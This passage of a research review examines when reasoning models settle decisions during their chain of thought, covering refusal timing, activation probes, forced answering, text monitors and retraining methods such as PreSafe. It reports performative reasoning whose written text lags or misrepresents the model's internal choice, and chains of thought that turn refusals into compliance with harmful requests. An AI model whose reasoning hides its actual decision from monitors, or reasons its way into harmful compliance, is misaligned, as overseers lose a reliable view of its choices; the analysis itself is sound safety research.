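A more serious problem is that the method seems to force an answer. As Ri and colleagues describe it, they cut the chain short and sample final responses without letting the model finish thinking. A forced answer may differ from the one the full chain would reach, so disagreement could be zero at both 20% and 100% even if the answer had reversed in between. Low disagreement at 20% shows that the model has a consistent response available by then. To show that the remaining 80% would not change it, the experimenters would have to let the model continue reasoning from the cut, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did, or compare the responses at 20% and 100% of the same chain.

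Ri and colleagues' sentence-level experiment does compare across time, and it is better evidence. They took four chains for each of 500 prompts and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Where a chain swung from one side to the other, they cut it just before and just after the swing and sampled 100 responses from each cut. Only 15% to 34% of chains contained a swing, and 71% to 92% of the swings produced no statistically significant change in the refusal rate. They call these swings performative. The other swings nearly always moved responses in the direction the text suggested.

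The abstract's figure of about 74% is the share of swings that began when the outcome was "locked", meaning that at least 95% of the forced responses were already on one side. A locked outcome could still change during the swing, so the count of performative swings measures more directly whether the text made a difference. Both figures cover only open reversals of stance. They leave out chains that examine a request and move steadily to a refusal, even if the examination produced the refusal.

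Dividing the number of effective swings per chain by the number of all swings gives 8% for Qwen3-8B, 13% for Olmo-3-7B-Think, 21% for Phi-4-Reasoning and 28% for gpt-oss-20b. Changes of stance are thus most often effective in gpt-oss-20b, which is also the model whose refusals form gradually, according to Yamaguchi and colleagues.

Ri and colleagues then switched thinking off and compared the majority outcome over 32 responses per prompt with the majority outcome when thinking was on. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Thinking made three of the models more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and made gpt-oss-20b more likely to refuse both. These results are strong evidence that thinking did not improve the models' judgment about safety, but weaker evidence about when the models decide,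 because a model that has to respond at once may take a shortcut to the same outcome it would otherwise reach through its chain of thought. A majority label also hides shifts within the majority, such as a rise in refusals from 55% to 95%.

Other work on safety and the chain of thought offers evidence for both early and late decisions. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) reports that a linear probe on early parts of the chain can predict whether the final response will be safe, and that activations are much better predictors than the text. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (2025), as Ri and colleagues summarize it, describes poorly aligned reasoning models whose internal refusal signal stays strong through most of the chain and collapses just before the response.

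### How both studies can be right

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we consider how many prompts are borderline. If few are, a probe can score well overall even when the chain of thought settles every borderline case, as in the worked example of 1,000 requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined borderline cases closely, while Ri and colleagues averaged their probe scores over all prompts.

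The spreads in the table of four models limit how many prompts could be borderline. A prompt with even odds has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so gpt-oss-20b's average of 0.045 means that at most 9% of prompts had even odds for that model. The limit is 21% for Qwen3-8B, and 42% and 46% for the two DeepSeek models. The true shares are lower, since prompts with uneven odds and differences in the quality of compliant responses also add to the spread.

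Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs. At a temperature of 0.7, close to the setting Yamaguchi and colleagues used, 11% to 20% did.

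Some of that is noise. Even at temperature zero, where the runs should be nearly identical, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label, partly because of small numerical differences on the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent. A change from refusal to partial compliance also counts as much as a full reversal. Under a stricter standard, which counts a prompt as unstable only if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agree, 7% to 12% of prompts were unstable.

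Larsen studied instruction-tuned models, so his figures are only a rough guide to reasoning models. They do show how much the results depend on the prompts. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable, and none of those about self-harm were. A benchmark with many copyright requests would therefore make the model seem to decide whether to refuse as it writes, while one made up mostly of self-harm requests would make it seem to decide in advance.

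The remaining disagreement is partly about how to describe the same finding. On prompt A, all responses that follow a given chain agree. If the opening sentence settled the choice, they would also agree when the experimenter cut the chain at 20%. Ri and colleagues would find no disagreement and take this as evidence that thinking is not deliberative. Yamaguchi and colleagues would see that different chains led to different outcomes and conclude that the chain matters. Both would be correct, because the model would make its choice after the chain began but too early for the later reasoning to change it.

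The choices of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B often depend on the first sentence, yet it is also among the extra models in which Ri and colleagues found refusals and compliance well separated at the first token. The two findings are compatible if the state at the first token reflects how likely the model is to refuse each request, and the first sentence settles the requests that could go either way.

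Ri and colleagues could test this interpretation with their existing data by checking whether their probe's mistakes occur mainly on the prompts with mixed outcomes.

### When a random draw picks the outcome

The opening-sentence results suggest a third possibility, that random sampling early in the chain of thought determines the choice. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains for some request begin by describing what the user is asking, and all of these end in refusal. The other 40% begin by taking up the task, and all of these end in compliance. Even the best probe at the last prompt token could only give a 60% chance of refusal, but after one sentence the outcome would be certain. The model's state at the end of the prompt would set the odds, and the random draw of a few early tokens would determine the outcome, so the model would neither have decided before the text nor deliberated in it.

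Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, found such turning points in GPT-3.5, an older chat model without reasoning training. They went through one answer token by token. At each position, they substituted the other tokens the model might plausibly have drawn and sampled new continuations from each. They calculated the probability of an outcome at position *t* by summing *p*(*w*) × *P*(outcome | *w*) over the candidate tokens *w*, where *p*(*w*) is the chance that the model draws *w* there.

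In many responses, the probability of a given final answer stayed stable for a while and then jumped. On one trivia question, the correct name was the most likely answer until the 34th token, when nearly all the probability moved to a wrong name. Some of the tokens that triggered these jumps were words clearly relevant to the answer, but others were punctuation marks or spaces. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a model that shifts unexpectedly like this may not plan its answer in advance, and may in effect decide as each token is sampled.

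One safety measure that Ri and colleagues tested in reasoning models gives every chain of thought the same opening, "Let's think about safety first." In Olmo-3-7B-Think, this cut compliance with harmful prompts from 71% to 31%, but it raised refusals of harmless ones from 21% to 49%. In gpt-oss-20b, both rates changed by only about four percentage points. An opening that made the model judge each request more carefully should have reduced both kinds of error. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, it seems mainly to have pushed the chain towards refusal whatever the request, as a randomly sampled opening might.

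When the DeepSeek model opens by writing that someone is asking how to commit a crime, it identifies something relevant about the situation, and a refusal that follows from it could count as a very short piece of reasoning. But the choice of opening looks random, because nothing in the prompt or the text gives the model grounds for describing the request differently from one run to the next. Two nearly identical openings both have the model "trying to figure out" the same crime, but one asks how "someone might" commit it and the other how "to" commit it. Their average scores were 0.86 and 0.48, though with 15 runs each, part of that gap could be luck.

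A larger set of paraphrases would help distinguish the two readings. An experimenter could write twenty openings that say the user is asking for help with a crime and twenty that start on the task, then have the model finish each one many times. If the outcome depends on which set the opening comes from, the model is responding to how it has described the request, whereas if outcomes vary as much within each set as between the sets, the wording alone determines the outcome. Running the same test a few sentences further into the reasoning would show whether gpt-oss-20b converges more slowly because it is weighing reasons or because it goes through a longer series of small random choices.

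## Tracking when the choice settles during the chain of thought

Resampling after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so most studies that follow a choice through the chain of thought instead read it from the activations or force the model to answer early. Their results vary widely. On exam questions that mainly test recall, a large reasoning model's answer is often readable from the first sentence. When a smaller model had to choose whether to join a conversation, its choice was hard to read until the last quarter of its reasoning.

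### Comparing the activations with the text

Boppana and colleagues studied two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. They used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At each point in the chain of thought, they used three methods to try to predict which option the model would finally choose.

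The experimenters tracked the model's choice in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations. They also used forced answering, comparing the model's probabilities for the four letters. Finally, they gave the partial chain to a monitor, a second language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that saw only the text and could reply "N/A" if it did not yet point to an answer.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods improved gradually. In one MMLU chain about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the first step. DeepSeek-R1 nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

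Boppana and colleagues use "performativity" to mean the gap in accuracy between the monitor and the other methods. To measure it, they fitted a quadratic curve to each method's accuracy over the chain and took the slope at every 5% of the chain's length. The performativity rate is the average difference between the monitor's slope and that of the probe or forced answering.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
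|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate of 0.417 does not mean that 41.7% of the reasoning is performative. The average slope of a curve over the whole chain is just its net rise. If *P*(*x*) and *M*(*x*) are the accuracies of the probe and the monitor at a fraction *x* of the chain, and the absolute value comes after the averaging, the rate is roughly

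|[*P*(1) − *P*(0)] − [*M*(1) − *M*(0)]|.

The rate is how much the gap between the two methods changes from start to finish. If the probe rises from 0.80 to 0.95 while the monitor rises from 0.20 to 0.90, the gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.05, so the rate is 0.55. If the gap stayed at 0.60 throughout, the rate would be zero, even though the text would reveal much less.

DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that the probe and the monitor improved together, which doesn't rule out an early lean. Boppana and colleagues describe all three methods as starting near chance on these questions, but their appendix reports that the probe and the forced answer were both wrong on about 40% of questions at the start of the reasoning. So at least one was right on about 60%, whereas guessing two different options per question would include the right answer only 50% of the time.

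Counting the chains in which the probe is confident throughout shows more directly how often an answer is settled early. On MMLU, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and stayed there in 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains (41%) and 124 of 514 gpt-oss-120b chains (24%). Even on these easier questions, confidence was below 90% at some point in most chains. gpt-oss-120b has fewer confident chains but a slightly higher performativity rate by the probe measure, so the rate is a poor guide to how many answers are settled from the start.

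The monitor's instructions probably widen the early gap. They tell it not to solve the question itself, to treat a description of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" rather than guess too soon. The probe can use anything the activations contain about the question, and on MMLU it beats chance even before the reasoning begins. A useful test would be to have the monitor answer the question without seeing the chain and measure how often it agrees with DeepSeek-R1. On recall questions, a capable model would probably agree most of the time. Part of the gap would then come from how predictable the answers are, rather than from information missing from the text.

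Forced answering is stronger evidence, because the answer comes from the model itself. On MMLU, the answer forced at the very start usually matches the final one, and in those cases the reasoning has not changed the outcome. It may still have served as a check, as when a student who is fairly sure of an answer goes through the other options anyway. The "New World Order" chain is misleading mainly because it doesn't show how confident the model already was.

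### Why linear probes failed on exam answers

Boppana and colleagues first tried the kind of probe that had worked well for tool calls, a linear classifier that reads a single token's activations. Its accuracy in predicting the final option averaged 31.9% across all positions in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains, compared with 28.2% for a probe trained on random labels.

They had much more success with an attention probe, which reads all the tokens up to a given point and learns which of them to rely on. If **h**ₜ is the activation vector at token *t*, the probe gives that token a weight *a*ₜ proportional to exp(**q** · **h**ₜ), with the weights adding up to 1. It then scores the four options as

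**z** = **W** Σₜ *a*ₜ**h**ₜ,

where **q** and **W** are learned. With the same data and layer, its accuracy was 88.0%.

The results differ from those for tool calls partly because each tool-call probe had to work at only one position, whereas the linear probe for exam answers had to work at every token of every chain. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the final answer may be readable only at certain tokens, which an attention probe can find and a single-token probe usually misses.

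The label a probe predicts also matters. "Call a tool" means much the same thing on every request, so a single direction in the activations can represent it. Option B, however, stands for a different claim in every question, so a probe can predict the letter only if the activations link the favored claim to its label. Cox and colleagues' probes avoided this problem by predicting the answer's meaning.

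*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* suggests that position can't be the whole explanation. It used a linear probe on the last token of each sentence in the chain and predicted fairly well whether the response to a harmful request would be safe. That label also means the same thing in every prompt. Training a linear probe to predict the MMLU letter from the last prompt token alone would help separate the two explanations. Until then, a linear probe that fails partway through a chain is weak evidence that the model is undecided at that point. The same is true of the early dip in the tool-call probes.

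### Larger models and expressions of doubt

Boppana and colleagues also ran the MMLU questions through four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The attention probe's accuracy, averaged over the chain, rose with model size, from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 64.5% at 7 billion, 71.8% at 14 billion and 73.4% at 32 billion. For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Early in the reasoning, the gap between the probe and the monitor was smaller in the distilled models.

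This again looks like an effect of difficulty, since a model with 671 billion parameters may simply recall the answer to a question that is hard for one with 1.5 billion. But the full DeepSeek-R1 differs from the distilled models in training and architecture as well as size. The probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also worked only at some layers, possibly because their training was unstable. The comparison among the small models is cleaner, though the three larger ones had fairly similar curves.

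If a model's reasoning is performative, the doubt it expresses may be performative too. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains, these made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

According to the abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's predictions. The figures support a weaker claim, since expressions of doubt are still about half as common in confident chains as in the others, and a fair number therefore don't correspond to any visible uncertainty in the activations. The comparison group also includes every chain whose confidence was below 90% at any point, even if its prediction never shifted much.

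On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large change in the probe's confidence as it was elsewhere. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results for both models changed with the size of the window and the threshold for a large change. These data can't show whether the model usually changes its answer internally and then writes about it, or changes it by writing.

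One DeepSeek-R1 chain does contain an obvious change of answer. The question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. As the model went through the options, the probe's confidence in option B, which would have been right in Python 2, rose to 90%. At step 38, the model brought up the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction moved away from B. High probe confidence partway through a chain therefore does not guarantee that the choice is settled.

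### Stopping the reasoning early

Stopping the reasoning as soon as an accurate probe's confidence passes a threshold could save computing time. On MMLU, stopping DeepSeek-R1 at a 95% threshold and using the probe's answer saved 80% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy but saved only 40% of the tokens (30% according to the abstract).

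These savings are a practical measure of how much text follows once the answer becomes available, but they don't show that the rest of the chain would have left every answer unchanged. If later reasoning corrects some answers and makes about as many others wrong, accuracy stays level even though the choices hadn't settled. Comparing each early answer with the model's own final answer would distinguish unchanged answers from changes that cancel out, and the probe's predictions along the chain already contain the data for this comparison.

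### A different measure of commitment

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared internal and written answers in nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, three of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used seven benchmarks in mathematics, logic, planning, science and other subjects. In 61.9% of reasoning steps on average, the internal signal and the text agreed on whether the model had reached the answer.

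Li and colleagues measured the internal signal with the logit lens. It takes the calculation that turns the top layer's output into token scores and applies it to other layers, which shows what token the model would favor if it stopped computing there. They counted the model as committed if the probability of the correct answer's token was above 0.3 at the end of a step. They counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer, or a variant of it, had appeared anywhere in the chain so far. The two measures agree on a step if both are positive or both are negative.

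The other 38.1% of steps include both cases where the model had decided before the text showed it and cases where the text had mentioned the answer but the lens gave it a low probability. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average timing gap was negative, which by Li and colleagues' definition means that the answer appeared in the text first. This conflicts with their interpretation that models retrieve an answer before writing the reasoning to support it.

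The measure also tracks the correct answer instead of the one the model will give, so a model that is firmly set on a wrong answer counts as uncommitted. And it estimates the next token, which is seldom the answer in the middle of a derivation. In one mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out the inequality that gives a minimum of 16, and the lens still put the answer's probability at 0.00. The probability was 1.00 at the next step, which stated the minimum. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may detect a readiness to write the answer rather than knowledge of the solution.

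The results on MMLU-Pro also look suspicious. Four models have agreement scores of about 0.9, and the other five score between 0.13 and 0.25. Qwen2.5-32B scores 0.897, while the DeepSeek-R1 distilled model with the same architecture scores 0.231. A split this sharp could easily come from how the models write their answers, for instance whether the expected string appears early. This pair of scores also accounts for most of the apparent effect of distillation at 32 billion parameters, where distillation lowered average agreement by 0.106, but by only 0.012 once Li and colleagues excluded MMLU-Pro. Distillation had almost no effect at 7 billion parameters and raised agreement slightly at 14 billion.

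The abstract also reports that 58.0% of mismatches are "confabulated" steps, where the model keeps reasoning after its answer has stabilized. A step counts as confabulated if the two measures disagree and the probability of the answer changes by less than 0.02, even if that probability is near zero. About 85% of these steps come from chains where the internal signal did not lead the text by two or more steps, so most of them can't be evidence that the answer formed long before the text reached it.

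Li and colleagues ran a more direct test. They cut chains at one of these steps, forced an answer and compared its accuracy with that from a cut one or two steps away in the same chain. Cutting at the marked step gave more correct answers on logical deduction (by 8.0 percentage points), tracking shuffled objects (7.7), a planning task called ProsQA (10.3) and MMLU-Pro (4.5). It made no reliable difference on competition mathematics, GPQA-Diamond or a set of formal logic problems. The comparison favored the marked step because they picked the one where the correct answer had the highest probability. Still, the difference between tasks roughly fits Boppana and colleagues' results, which suggest that less is left to compute late in the chain when the answer is simple.

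Another result, which seems to contradict that pattern, depends on a single benchmark, ProsQA. Across 35 pairings of model and benchmark, the two measures agreed less where the chain of thought improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42), which would mean that the text is least informative about timing where the chain helps most. Without ProsQA, the correlation is +0.09. On ProsQA, models were almost never right without a chain and were right more than 94% of the time with one. If they had the answer within a step or two, as the lens results suggest, it is hard to see why they couldn't give it immediately. The lens may instead be picking up words that the model is about to use in its working.

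### Choices that settle late

*Why2Speak* provides the clearest evidence for a late decision. Qwen3-8B's choice to speak up or stay silent became easy for probes to predict only near the end of its reasoning. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, the probes' AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68, close to the text-only baseline.

The flat stretch is limited evidence that the model had not yet chosen. There were only 196 examples, and the probes were linear and read single tokens at arbitrary points in the chain, like those that failed on DeepSeek-R1's exam answers. An attention probe might have found the choice earlier. The poor result at the last prompt token is stronger evidence, because linear probes predicted tool calls very well from that position. By the end of the chain, the model may have written down what it intends to do, so the high score there may only reflect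 the probe detecting that sentence. The choice could have formed anywhere in the last quarter of the reasoning, or somewhat earlier in a form the probes missed.

Even so, a late decision is plausible here. With thinking switched off, the same model spoke at 98.9% of the moments that called for silence, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned first, so any initial leaning can't have been a good guide to the choice it made after reasoning.

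A signal can also be strong for most of the chain and then disappear. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* reports this pattern for the refusal signal in poorly aligned models, while well-aligned models show little or no drop. An observer who read the signal halfway through a poorly aligned model's chain would confidently but incorrectly predict a refusal.

The paper describes this as a change from intending to refuse to intending to comply. The early signal may instead represent the model's recognition that the request is harmful, which a poorly aligned model never turns into a decision to refuse. In that case, the signal never tracked the choice, so the choice need not have reversed at the end. Under either interpretation, the final tokens of the thinking matter, and a high score in the middle of the chain does not show that the outcome is settled.

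*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* finds a more gradual pattern. It tested reasoning models fine-tuned on mathematics and science without further safety training. The experimenters cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model respond immediately. They graded the probe by its F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of its "safe" predictions that were correct with the share of safe responses it identified.

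The probe predicted the model's response after the full chain with an F1 score of about 50 when it had none of the chain. The score rose steadily as the probe was given more of the chain, reaching 75 to 80 at the end. Guessing at the base rate scored 27 on shorter chains from one of these models, so a good part of the signal seems to be present before the reasoning starts. The paper concludes that reliable prediction requires about half of the chain.

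The average could rise steadily even if each choice formed suddenly, as long as the turning points came at different places in different chains. Some of the error that remains at the end of the chain may come from choices that were still open when the thinking ended. These models learned from chains written by DeepSeek-R1, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that similar distilled models can give different responses after the same finished chain.

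One result in the paper does favor early settling. Probes trained on finished chains predicted later responses from partial chains better than probes trained specifically for that task. This would make sense if the signal that accompanies the final choice is often present early in the chain. The result also fits Ri and colleagues' finding that forced responses mostly agree with one another 20% of the way through a chain, although that agreement doesn't rule out a later reversal.

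### What makes a choice settle early

How difficult a task is for the particular model explains more of these results than any other factor. DeepSeek-R1 can answer many MMLU questions immediately, and its answers are readable early. On GPQA-Diamond, where it often can't, the readings improve along with the text. The smallest distilled model behaves on MMLU much as the full model does on harder questions. The conversation task also fits this pattern. It needs no long calculation, but Qwen3-8B makes very poor choices on it when it has to act immediately.

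One exception is gpt-oss-120b, which still had a performativity rate of 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on MMLU and applied them to GPQA-Diamond unchanged, where they were only 50.7% accurate for gpt-oss-120b. But forced answering, which needs no trained probe, gave a similar rate of 0.185. Models evidently differ in how soon their text reveals an answer, even on the same hard questions.

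It is still unclear whether recall matters separately from difficulty, because the two main benchmarks differ in both. MMLU questions are easier and depend more on recall, while GPQA-Diamond questions are harder and usually take several steps. An obscure fact is hard to recall, but reasoning may not help much, so the answer might stay uncertain throughout instead of settling late. A large model may have the result of a short sum before it writes anything, even though the sum takes more than one step. MMLU's 57 subjects include mathematics and logic as well as history and law, so Boppana and colleagues could start by splitting their existing results by subject and by whether the model can answer correctly without a chain of thought.

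The kind of choice also seems to matter, although no study has varied it while holding the model and method fixed. When a model can answer an exam question correctly without reasoning, its chain of thought is unlikely to change the answer. A model can detect early that a request is harmful and still comply, so part of the decision to refuse may settle long before the rest. Tool calls may resemble easy exam questions when the list of tools makes the right action obvious, and the conversation task when it doesn't. To test this directly, researchers could give one model all of these choices, match them by how often its immediate choice agrees with its final one, and track each through the chain of thought with the same attention probe and forced answers.

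## Removing, reversing or retraining the reasoning

Researchers use probes and forced answers to track a choice through a chain of thought that the model wrote in its usual way. In other experiments, they delete the chain, swap it for another, make the model act before it explains, switch thinking off, or retrain the model to reason differently. These experiments test more directly whether the chain affects the choice, but they put the model in an unfamiliar situation, where it may not behave as it does in ordinary runs.

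### Deleting or replacing the chain

For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 responses in which the instruction-tuned model had answered correctly. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and the words that introduce the final answer, then let the model finish. In the other, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the model's reasoning, such as adding a negation, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the lowest and highest share of changed answers among the five models.

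| Task | Ellipsis | Misleading chain |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acts | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer before the chain of thought but hold it "defeasibly", meaning they can still revise it. This fits the anachronism results, in which the models rarely needed a chain to answer but often followed a misleading one.

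But the model may also start with no answer and use whatever text it has when it must respond. It would then rely mostly on the chain, or on the question alone if an ellipsis replaces the chain. The ellipsis test shows that the model can answer from the question alone, but not that it does so in an ordinary run, where the question and the chain usually support the same answer. The social judgments are harder to explain this way. In four of the five models, a misleading chain changed at most 18% of them, so something other than the chain kept most answers in place. The model could have settled on an answer early or reconsidered the question at the end.

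The ellipsis figures probably also understate how much the reasoning contributes. Qwen 2.5 3B gets 83.2% of the logic questions right with a chain and 72.4% without one. So at least 13% of the answers it gets right with a chain, or six or seven out of 50, should be wrong without one, but the ellipsis changed none. This is probably because the ellipsis prompt still included four worked examples with full reasoning, which the ordinary no-reasoning prompt left out. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the ellipsis version easier.

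They did not try these replacements on gpt-oss-20b, their only reasoning model. It may well depend more on its chain of thought, as it did in Okcu and colleagues' maze.

### Making the model decide first

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* compares reasoning before a decision with reasoning after it, in models that control vehicles and robots. The driving model, developed at the carmaker Li Auto, receives a camera image and an instruction. In one task it chooses a direction in an underground garage, for example to find the exit. In the other it plots a path towards a target such as a parked car. The experimenters trained one version to write its reasoning before the decision, another to write the same reasoning after it, a third on a mixture of both orders, and a fourth on decisions alone.

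| Training | Order when tested | Direction (F1, %) | Average path error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think first | Think first | 72.14 | 1.83 |
| Decide first | Decide first | 74.50 | 1.80 |
| Half of each | Think first | 71.71 | 1.87 |
| Half of each | Decide first | 74.04 | 1.83 |
| Decisions only | No reasoning | 73.49 | 1.82 |
| Think first, with edited reasoning | Think first | 73.85 | 1.74 |

Written reasoning cannot influence a decision that comes before it, so these results show that the model can decide at least as well without using its written reasoning. They leave open whether a model that reasons first has already decided before it starts writing.

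The main comparison also mixes the effects of training and order, as the paper notes. The version trained on both orders avoids this problem, because the same weights produce both results, and it too did better when it decided first. The abstract also describes a test in which a model trained only to think first has to decide first, but the tables comparing the two orders don't include this result. The closest result comes from two general video models, which gained 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points on three benchmarks when prompted to answer before explaining.

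Thinking first is not always worse, though. Training the model on shorter reasoning that kept only the details relevant to the task gave the lowest path error in the table (last row). In robot manipulation, thinking first had a success rate of 67.1%, compared with 62.0% for no reasoning and 69.2% for deciding first.

A different measurement bears more closely on whether the text determines the decision. The experimenters replaced the finished reasoning with padding and calculated how far the log-probability of the correct decision fell:

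*c* = log *p*(decision | image, prompt, reasoning) − log *p*(decision | image, prompt, padding).

On the direction task, the average fall was 1.81 for the model trained only to think first, which means the probability was divided by about six. For the model trained on both orders, the fall was 0.31 when it thought first, a factor of about 1.4. Both models reasoned before acting and performed about equally well, but the model trained only to think first relied far more on its reasoning. On the path task, even that model barely used its reasoning (a fall of 0.09).

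Wrong reasoning greatly lowered the think-first model's score on the direction task. The score fell from 72.14% to 11.84% when the experimenters inserted a fixed passage that always ended in a right turn, and to 16.80% when they kept the model's own description of the scene and reversed only the directions in its conclusion. Both passages state the decision outright, so the second result doesn't rule out simple copying of words, although the paper argues that it does. In one example, the altered text mentions a left-turn sign and then concludes that the car should turn right. A model that had decided before writing could still learn to copy its action from the last line of its reasoning, so the test doesn't show when the model decided. Cox and colleagues' misleading chains are more informative here because they never state the answer.

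### Switching thinking off

There is good evidence that the chain of thought can change whether a model refuses a request. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave harmful requests to three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with thinking on and off. The table shows the share of requests the models failed to refuse on three safety benchmarks, and their accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The "retrained" rows show results for the models after training with a method described below.

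| Model | Condition | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Thinking on | 70.9% | 79.6% | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| 7B | Thinking off | 3.1% | 24.8% | 11.2% | 19.3% |
| 7B | Retrained, thinking on | 3.4% | 24.4% | 3.8% | 46.0% |
| 8B | Thinking on | 32.3% | 71.1% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| 8B | Thinking off | 3.6% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 14.0% |
| 8B | Retrained, thinking on | 0.0% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 47.3% |
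| 14B | Thinking on | 53.7% | 66.8% | 49.0% | 56.7% |
| 14B | Thinking off | 0.5% | 14.5% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| 14B | Retrained, thinking on | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 49.3% |

Chen and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that safety degrades only after thinking is enabled, since the models still failed to refuse 14.5% to 27.0% of the WildJailbreak prompts with thinking off. But on StrongReject, thinking raised the 7B model's failure rate by 68 percentage points, so the model would have refused most of these prompts if it had answered immediately.

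The rates depend on which language model judges the responses. For the 8B model with thinking on, the StrongReject figure is 32.3% in this comparison, which used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and 52.9% in the paper's main results, which used DeepSeek-V3.2. But no plausible difference between judges could account for a gap of 68 points. Chen and colleagues also don't report how often the models refuse harmless requests with thinking off, which is a more serious weakness in the evidence. If a model becomes more cautious about everything in that mode, some of its apparent safety is just a general tendency to refuse.

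These results look very different from those of Ri and colleagues, who found that at least 70% of prompts kept the same majority outcome when they switched thinking off. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. Ri and colleagues compared four models, none of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a distilled DeepSeek model's refusals often depended on the first sentence of its chain. Chen and colleagues' own tests with shortened chains similarly suggest that a few dozen tokens of reasoning are enough to turn a likely refusal into compliance. On WildJailbreak, the failure rate stayed high as they cut the permitted length from 1,024 tokens to 32, and dropped sharply only when almost no reasoning was left.

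A probe could accurately predict the outcome before the chain of thought begins even when the chain changes that outcome. For example, a probe trained on runs with thinking on could learn to recognize requests that the model refuses without thinking but complies with after thinking. It would then correctly predict compliance, even though the model would have refused without the chain.

### Training a model to refuse before it reasons

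Since the models refused more reliably without thinking, Chen and colleagues trained them to decide whether to refuse before the chain of thought. Their method, PreSafe, starts with a teacher, which can be a separate model or the same model with thinking off. They record which requests the teacher refuses and train a small text classifier to estimate the probability *p*′ that the teacher would refuse a given request.

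They then attach a temporary linear layer to the reasoning model. It averages the model's final-layer activations over the prompt and converts the average into its own refusal probability *p*. This is much like a probe, except that the training also changes the model, so that its activations come to contain the teacher's decision. The model learns from ordinary examples at the same time, which show it reasoning about harmless requests and refusing harmful ones immediately. The total loss is

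*L* = *L*(examples) + 0.5 × *L*(*p*, *p*′),

where the second term grows as *p* moves away from *p*′. The researchers remove the extra layer after training.

Across six reasoning models, failure rates on StrongReject ranged from 26.0% to 67.0% before PreSafe retraining and from 2.9% to 7.1% after it. On WildJailbreak, they ranged from 51.2% to 64.4% before and from 14.0% to 24.8% after. The models refused 4.0% to 16.8% of harmless requests before retraining and 7.0% to 13.8% after, with the 7B model's rate rising from 4.0% to 11.4%. In the table above, each model was its own teacher, with thinking turned off. This retraining lowered the mathematics scores of the 7B and 14B models somewhat and raised that of the 8B model.

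Only the extra layer acts directly on the state before the chain, so it matters how much of the improvement came from that layer. With the training examples alone, the 7B model's failure rate on StrongReject fell from 66.0% to 11.2%, and adding the layer brought it down to 5.4%. On WildJailbreak, the rate fell from 64.4% to only 53.6% with the examples alone, but to 18.8% with the full method. The examples seem to be enough for plainly harmful requests, but on disguised ones, changing how the model represents the prompt accounted for most of the reduction.

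PreSafe shows that training can move a refusal ahead of the reasoning, and that this can change what the model does. It is weaker evidence about when models without this training decide, because the retrained model refuses early as a result of training examples that included refusals with no chain of thought.

### Training away the text after the answer

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) tried to train performative reasoning out of two of the same distilled models, the 7B and the 8B.

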